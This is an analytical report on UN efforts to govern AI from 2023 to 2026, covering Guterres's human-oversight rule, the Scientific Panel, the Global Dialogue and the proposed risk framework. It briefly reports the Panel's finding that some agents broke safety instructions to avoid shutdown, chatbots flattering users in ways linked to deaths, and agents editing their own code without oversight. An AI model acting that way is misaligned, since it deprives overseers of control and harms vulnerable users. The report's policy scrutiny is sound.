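Guterres made his main demand for human oversight when discussing red lines. He said that "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer" in every high-stakes decision "in justice, in healthcare, in policing".

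Taken literally, this would let a judge see a computer's estimate that a defendant will reoffend, but the judge would have to decide the sentence independently. A doctor could use an AI reading of a scan but would have to make the diagnosis. Police could not arrest someone merely because a face-recognition system had reported a match. In each case a person would also have to explain the decision and take the consequences if it was wrong. That person would therefore need enough information and time to form a separate view, and the authority to reject the machine's output. The institution would have to record the system's recommendation and the person's decision.

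Guterres had said more about this at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI for humanity* (2026), he called for "meaningful human oversight" and said that people must understand how decisions are made, "challenge them and get answers". In Geneva he left out the right to challenge a decision, which gives the person affected a way to find out whether anyone really reviewed the case.

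He did not define a high-stakes decision, and his three fields could be examples or a complete list. If they are a complete list, the rule leaves out welfare, credit, hiring and asylum, and would not have covered Smart Check, Amsterdam's welfare algorithm. If they are only examples, someone has to decide what else belongs. Even within health care, it is hard to say which decisions the rule should cover. An implanted defibrillator automatically shocks a failing heart, and the patient could die if a doctor had to approve each shock first.

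Software that informs decisions can also end up making some of them. For example, if a hospital's software sorts scans and sends only the suspicious ones to a doctor, it has decided every case the doctor doesn't see.

Guterres also did not say what counts as a real human review. An official who has to approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, without breaks, and would comply with the wording of the rule while doing little more than clicking a button. Guterres described this temptation in his passage on vibe-coding: "Don't look too closely. Seems to work? Good enough." A usable rule would need some test of the review, such as a minimum time per case or a check on how often reviewers overrule the system, although a reviewer who never overrules it may have stopped reading or may simply have an excellent system.

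It is also unclear who should "answer". It could be the official who approved the decision, the institution that bought the system or the company that built it. Elsewhere in the speech he said that those who build AI must be accountable, but not how they should share responsibility with the people who use it. Unless that is settled, a junior employee could be blamed for a fault that only the developer could have found.

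A more basic objection is that the human may be worse at the task. If a system reads scans more accurately than the available doctors, letting them overrule it could lead to deaths. In the clinic Guterres used as an example, AI is most useful if no specialist is on hand to read the scan, but then nobody is qualified to check the result. He placed the rule under human rights and did not claim that people make fewer mistakes. That justification is strong for courts and the police, where a person who may lose their liberty has a strong claim to reasons from someone who can be held responsible. It is weaker in medicine, where many patients would care more about getting the right diagnosis than about who made it.

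The rule is also much narrower than the warning before it. Guterres was alarmed by systems that write code and act online with little supervision, but most of that activity happens outside courts, hospitals and police stations. For that activity, he asked only for the common baselines and tests, not for a human decision. ITU (2026) quoted him as asking whether people would govern AI together "or let it govern us", which sounds like a warning about losing control, but the published speech has the milder "or let it shape us".

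### Bogdan-Martin on agency

Two days later, Bogdan-Martin spoke about control more directly in her summit keynote, *Together for AI for Good* (Bogdan-Martin, 2026). The keynote centred on two meanings of "agency": the growing ability of AI agents to act for people, and the human capacity for judgement and moral responsibility. She said agents might soon edit their own code and build further agents with little or no human oversight. She added that some people warned that the next AI system could be "the last one we are ever able to control", but did not say whether she agreed.

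Guterres had put obligations on companies and institutions, but she appealed to the people in the room to use their own agency "to keep humanity in the loop". Her main example was Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos who built a speech recognition system that works offline and fine-tuned it in Kiswahili. She said a pregnant woman who asks a chatbot in English about swollen legs would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, while one who asks in Kiswahili might hear that she need not worry. Human review would not solve this problem, because the woman is consulting the chatbot alone.

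She also spoke of "decisions that must stay human", but did not list them. She named hospitals, classrooms, courts, banks and government services as places where autonomous systems were spreading, a longer list than Guterres had given. Her claim that technology has agency only "if and when we humans decide to give it" is hard to reconcile with her warning about agents that build other agents, because people might choose to deploy the first agent and have no say over the next.

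Her most concrete proposal was a system of identities for AI agents. They now buy, sell and act for people, she said, but have no phone numbers, passports or ID numbers. ITU was bringing experts together to write standards for verifying agents. By the end of the week, the summit had announced a group to work on trusted digital identity and on keeping agents accountable. Such standards could help with the second half of Guterres's rule, because an investigator who can trace an agent to its owner knows whom to question. They would not help with the first half, because an agent with a verified identity can still act without anyone approving its decision.

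## What became of the things he asked for?

Governments have created the Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue that Guterres asked for, but they have not agreed on the guardrails he wanted in 2023. He also proposed an AI fund for developing countries, but no pledge to it had appeared in UN statements or news reports by early December 2026.

### The Advisory Body and the Global Digital Compact

Guterres could set up the Advisory Body without asking the member states, and he did so in 2023. Its 39 members included technology executives, officials and academics, according to a Reuters report, Geo News' *UN chief calls for AI curbs, end to wars* (2026). They finished their work in September 2024, in time for the Summit of the Future. Guterres, in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, listed what they recommended:

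- a scientific panel on AI
- a global dialogue on AI governance at the UN
- a global fund to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries
- a network to build skills and expertise, mainly in developing countries
- a standards exchange to make AI systems technically compatible
- a global data framework to help local AI industries grow
- a small AI office at the UN to assist with all of this

He supported all seven and asked governments to "be bold". Four months earlier, at the AI for Good summit, he had mentioned only the panel, the dialogue and a funded capacity-building effort.

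On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider declaration on international cooperation. In the Compact, states decided to create the panel and the dialogue. They had received the Advisory Body's final report only a few days earlier, so it can hardly have persuaded them, but they had known its earlier proposals for months. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of one of those proposals. The idea probably did come from there, but states took another eleven months to decide what the panel could do.

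### What the two bodies may do

In November 2024, the President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica to lead the negotiations, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) notes that the Assembly adopted the result by consensus on 26 August 2025.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restricts both bodies to civilian AI, so neither can address autonomous weapons.

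| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts with three-year terms, no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
| What it may do | Assess existing research, publish an annual report and shorter briefs, update the Assembly up to twice a year | Meet once a year for up to two days to discuss cooperation and share experience |
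| What it produces | Findings that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" | A summary by its two co-chairs |
| What it cannot do | Tell governments which policies to adopt, or make companies hand over data | Make rules for states or companies |

The resolution mentions the AI for Good summit only in scheduling the first Dialogue alongside it. It cites the Compact but neither Guterres's messages nor the Advisory Body. Its one important task for him was to run an open call for experts and recommend 40 for the Assembly to appoint.

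The Assembly gave him no new money for this. The UN Secretariat was to support both bodies "within existing resources", and the Assembly encouraged voluntary contributions, which donors have to make publicly. The Panel's secretariat has since thanked Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, an American philanthropy, and said that the Panel could not have done its work without them. Relying on so few donors could weaken the Panel's independence, on which its authority depends.

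### The American objection

Guterres drew his list from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. When the list came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

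The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition between countries.

This objection came less than six months after the United States had let the resolution creating both bodies pass without a vote. At that same meeting, it demanded a vote on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records. It could therefore have forced a vote on the AI resolution too.

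Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the vote and asked for developing countries to be fairly included in governing AI. Spain's representative answered the point about sovereignty more directly, saying that AI creates an interdependence that requires governance frameworks "that no State can build by itself". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Guterres called the appointments a "foundational step" and said the Panel would let all countries engage on an equal footing. The report credits him with establishing the Panel, but the Assembly made that decision.

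Some supporters also had reservations. Ukraine abstained because it thought the expert nominated by Russia might have a conflict of interest. Britain urged the experts to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

The resolution bars the Panel from even recommending a policy, so it does not support the charge that the UN was trying to regulate AI. But the Americans had some reason to expect pressure for more, and by November Guterres was asking states for a framework with independent oversight of advanced models. Spain's argument is strongest for countries that depend on AI systems built elsewhere. Companies in the United States build many of those systems, so the country has less to gain from shared rules and would give up more freedom by accepting them.

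It has not boycotted either body. Two of the 40 experts are American, and a White House adviser spoke at the first Dialogue.

### What the Panel found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July, after about three months of work. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The Panel cited evidence of AI's benefits. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and over 3 million researchers use the results. Radiologists have used AI to detect breast cancer earlier. The Panel added that access to AI alone does not bring equal benefits, because countries also need data, skills and working institutions.

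They also estimated that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

The Panel's most worrying findings concern AI agents. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. The Panel found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems and "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some agents had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These findings provide some of the evidence that Guterres left out when he spoke to the Dialogue five days later about shrinking human oversight.

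The Panel described harms that are already happening, and linked chatbots that agree with whatever their users believe to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It also described a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Dozens of governance instruments already exist, but hardly any measure whether they work.

Panel members described their agreement as broad and did not have to endorse every point. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. At the launch, however, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026).

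### The first Global Dialogue

The Dialogue began with an informal launch meeting in New York in September 2025 and held its first full session in Geneva the following July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants in all, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of those countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Even if he was counting only international meetings, the Dialogue included many governments that had not taken part in one before.

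The organisers had spent six months collecting views and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments have the power to make safety rules, but those with little AI of their own may reasonably worry more about missing the benefits than about controlling systems built abroad.

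The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary in place of a declaration negotiated by governments. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which they saw "emerging convergence": AI has great promise if people weigh its risks and build capacity; closing the divides between countries takes sustained investment; human rights, and children in particular, need protection throughout the life of an AI system; and no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

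Few governments would object to any of these four points. The third fits Guterres's child safety pledge but does not include his three rules. None of the four covers common tests for frontier systems or his demand that humans make high-stakes decisions, although the Assembly had put human oversight on the Dialogue's agenda.

The next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, may have to be more specific. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact, in which the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

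### Can a dialogue without binding rules change anything?

The United States feared the UN would regulate too much, but other critics think it is doing too little. Tanner and colleagues organised a private discussion among policy experts on 23 July. Several participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for developing countries to influence how the world governs AI. Others found it abstract and could not see where it would lead, given the change of leadership at the UN and the rivalry between major powers.

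Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued for legislation more bluntly in November, saying that "the horse has already bolted from the stables" and that only governments willing to legislate could rein in the concentration of power. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, she said it should, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. She might get that power through a law or a contract, but not from a discussion platform.

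The usual reply is that law takes time and that shared expectations can guide behaviour in the meantime. At an event described by the Global Network Initiative, the moderator argued that norms, standards and meetings such as the Dialogue can give direction "while regulation follows". Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, presented the creation of the platform itself as the main achievement.

The UN's climate science panel is a precedent for this view. Governments set it up in 1988 and adopted a climate treaty four years later, so a body without powers can help bring about law. But emissions kept rising after the treaty, and AI is changing faster than the climate. If the Panel's figure holds, the length of the tasks that agents can complete will double roughly two or three times between annual reports.

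The two countries with the most computing power are also building their own groups. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. By then, the American-led Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories. The experts at the July discussion doubted that either would soon produce much, because they saw few firm commitments in the Chinese plan and no public roadmap for the American one. One suggested that the UN could at best coordinate existing bodies.

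### Money for developing countries

In New Delhi on 18 February 2026, Guterres put a figure on his request for capacity-building. *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony* calls for a Global Fund on AI, with a target of $3 billion, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said this was less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single technology company. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion, but the sum is small by the industry's standards, at about 0.6% of a year's private investment in AI infrastructure by the figure he gave in Geneva.

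The network he wanted alongside the fund has made more progress. After Guterres spoke in Shanghai on 17 July, Karim (2026) reported in *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to it. Joining costs a country much less than endowing a fund, because the country can offer training or expertise from a centre it already has.

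The fund was still only a proposal in late November, according to a UN News report republished as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Participants in a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados that month urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. They also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, Xinhua reported. Neither report gives a figure. The UN was in a poor position to raise money because the United States had cut its contributions and objected to the organisation's work on AI.

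Guterres had also asked in 2024 for internet connections and for incentives that would lead companies to share AI's benefits locally. Some 2.2 billion people, a little over a quarter of humanity, are still offline. In July, ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission with Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. The commission has made connecting those people its priority. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft, the kind of companies Guterres wanted to give incentives to, but nobody has yet reported any incentives for them.

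### His last months in office

Guterres gave his final address to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. By then, AI had become a common subject there. During that year's high-level week, 135 leaders raised it, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

He asked the leading AI countries to share information about safety risks and cooperate on testing. He also asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", Geo News reported. Pacing is weaker than the pause he had doubted in 2023, but he was now willing to ask governments to consider the speed of development. Two days before the speech, the American treasury secretary said Washington had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The United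 States was evidently willing to discuss AI safety with its main rival while it objected to the UN's role.

Guterres went further on 23 November at the summit the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown. He called on states to start discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework because, he said, the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support for countries that could not manage this alone. This is his fullest account of the "essential guardrails" he requested in 2023.

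His one-year deadline, also reported in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), leaves little time. States needed eleven months to agree on the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue, neither of which can bind anyone. Independent evaluation would be much harder to negotiate, because companies would have to open their most valuable models to outsiders. The reports do not say whether the framework would be binding or who would do the evaluating. Guterres told the summit that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were not adequately equipped for the shift of power from states to companies.

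His deadline would fall in November 2027, but his term ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue it. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) says he is leaving at a critical moment for global AI governance.

The Security Council held its tenth straw poll on the succession on 30 November without finding a winner. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led with 11 of the 15 members in favour, but two of the five permanent members, who can veto any candidate, opposed her. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight votes in favour and one permanent member against. ABC News reported that some diplomats think one of the UN's under-secretaries-general could run the organisation as a caretaker if the Council does not agree by the end of the year.
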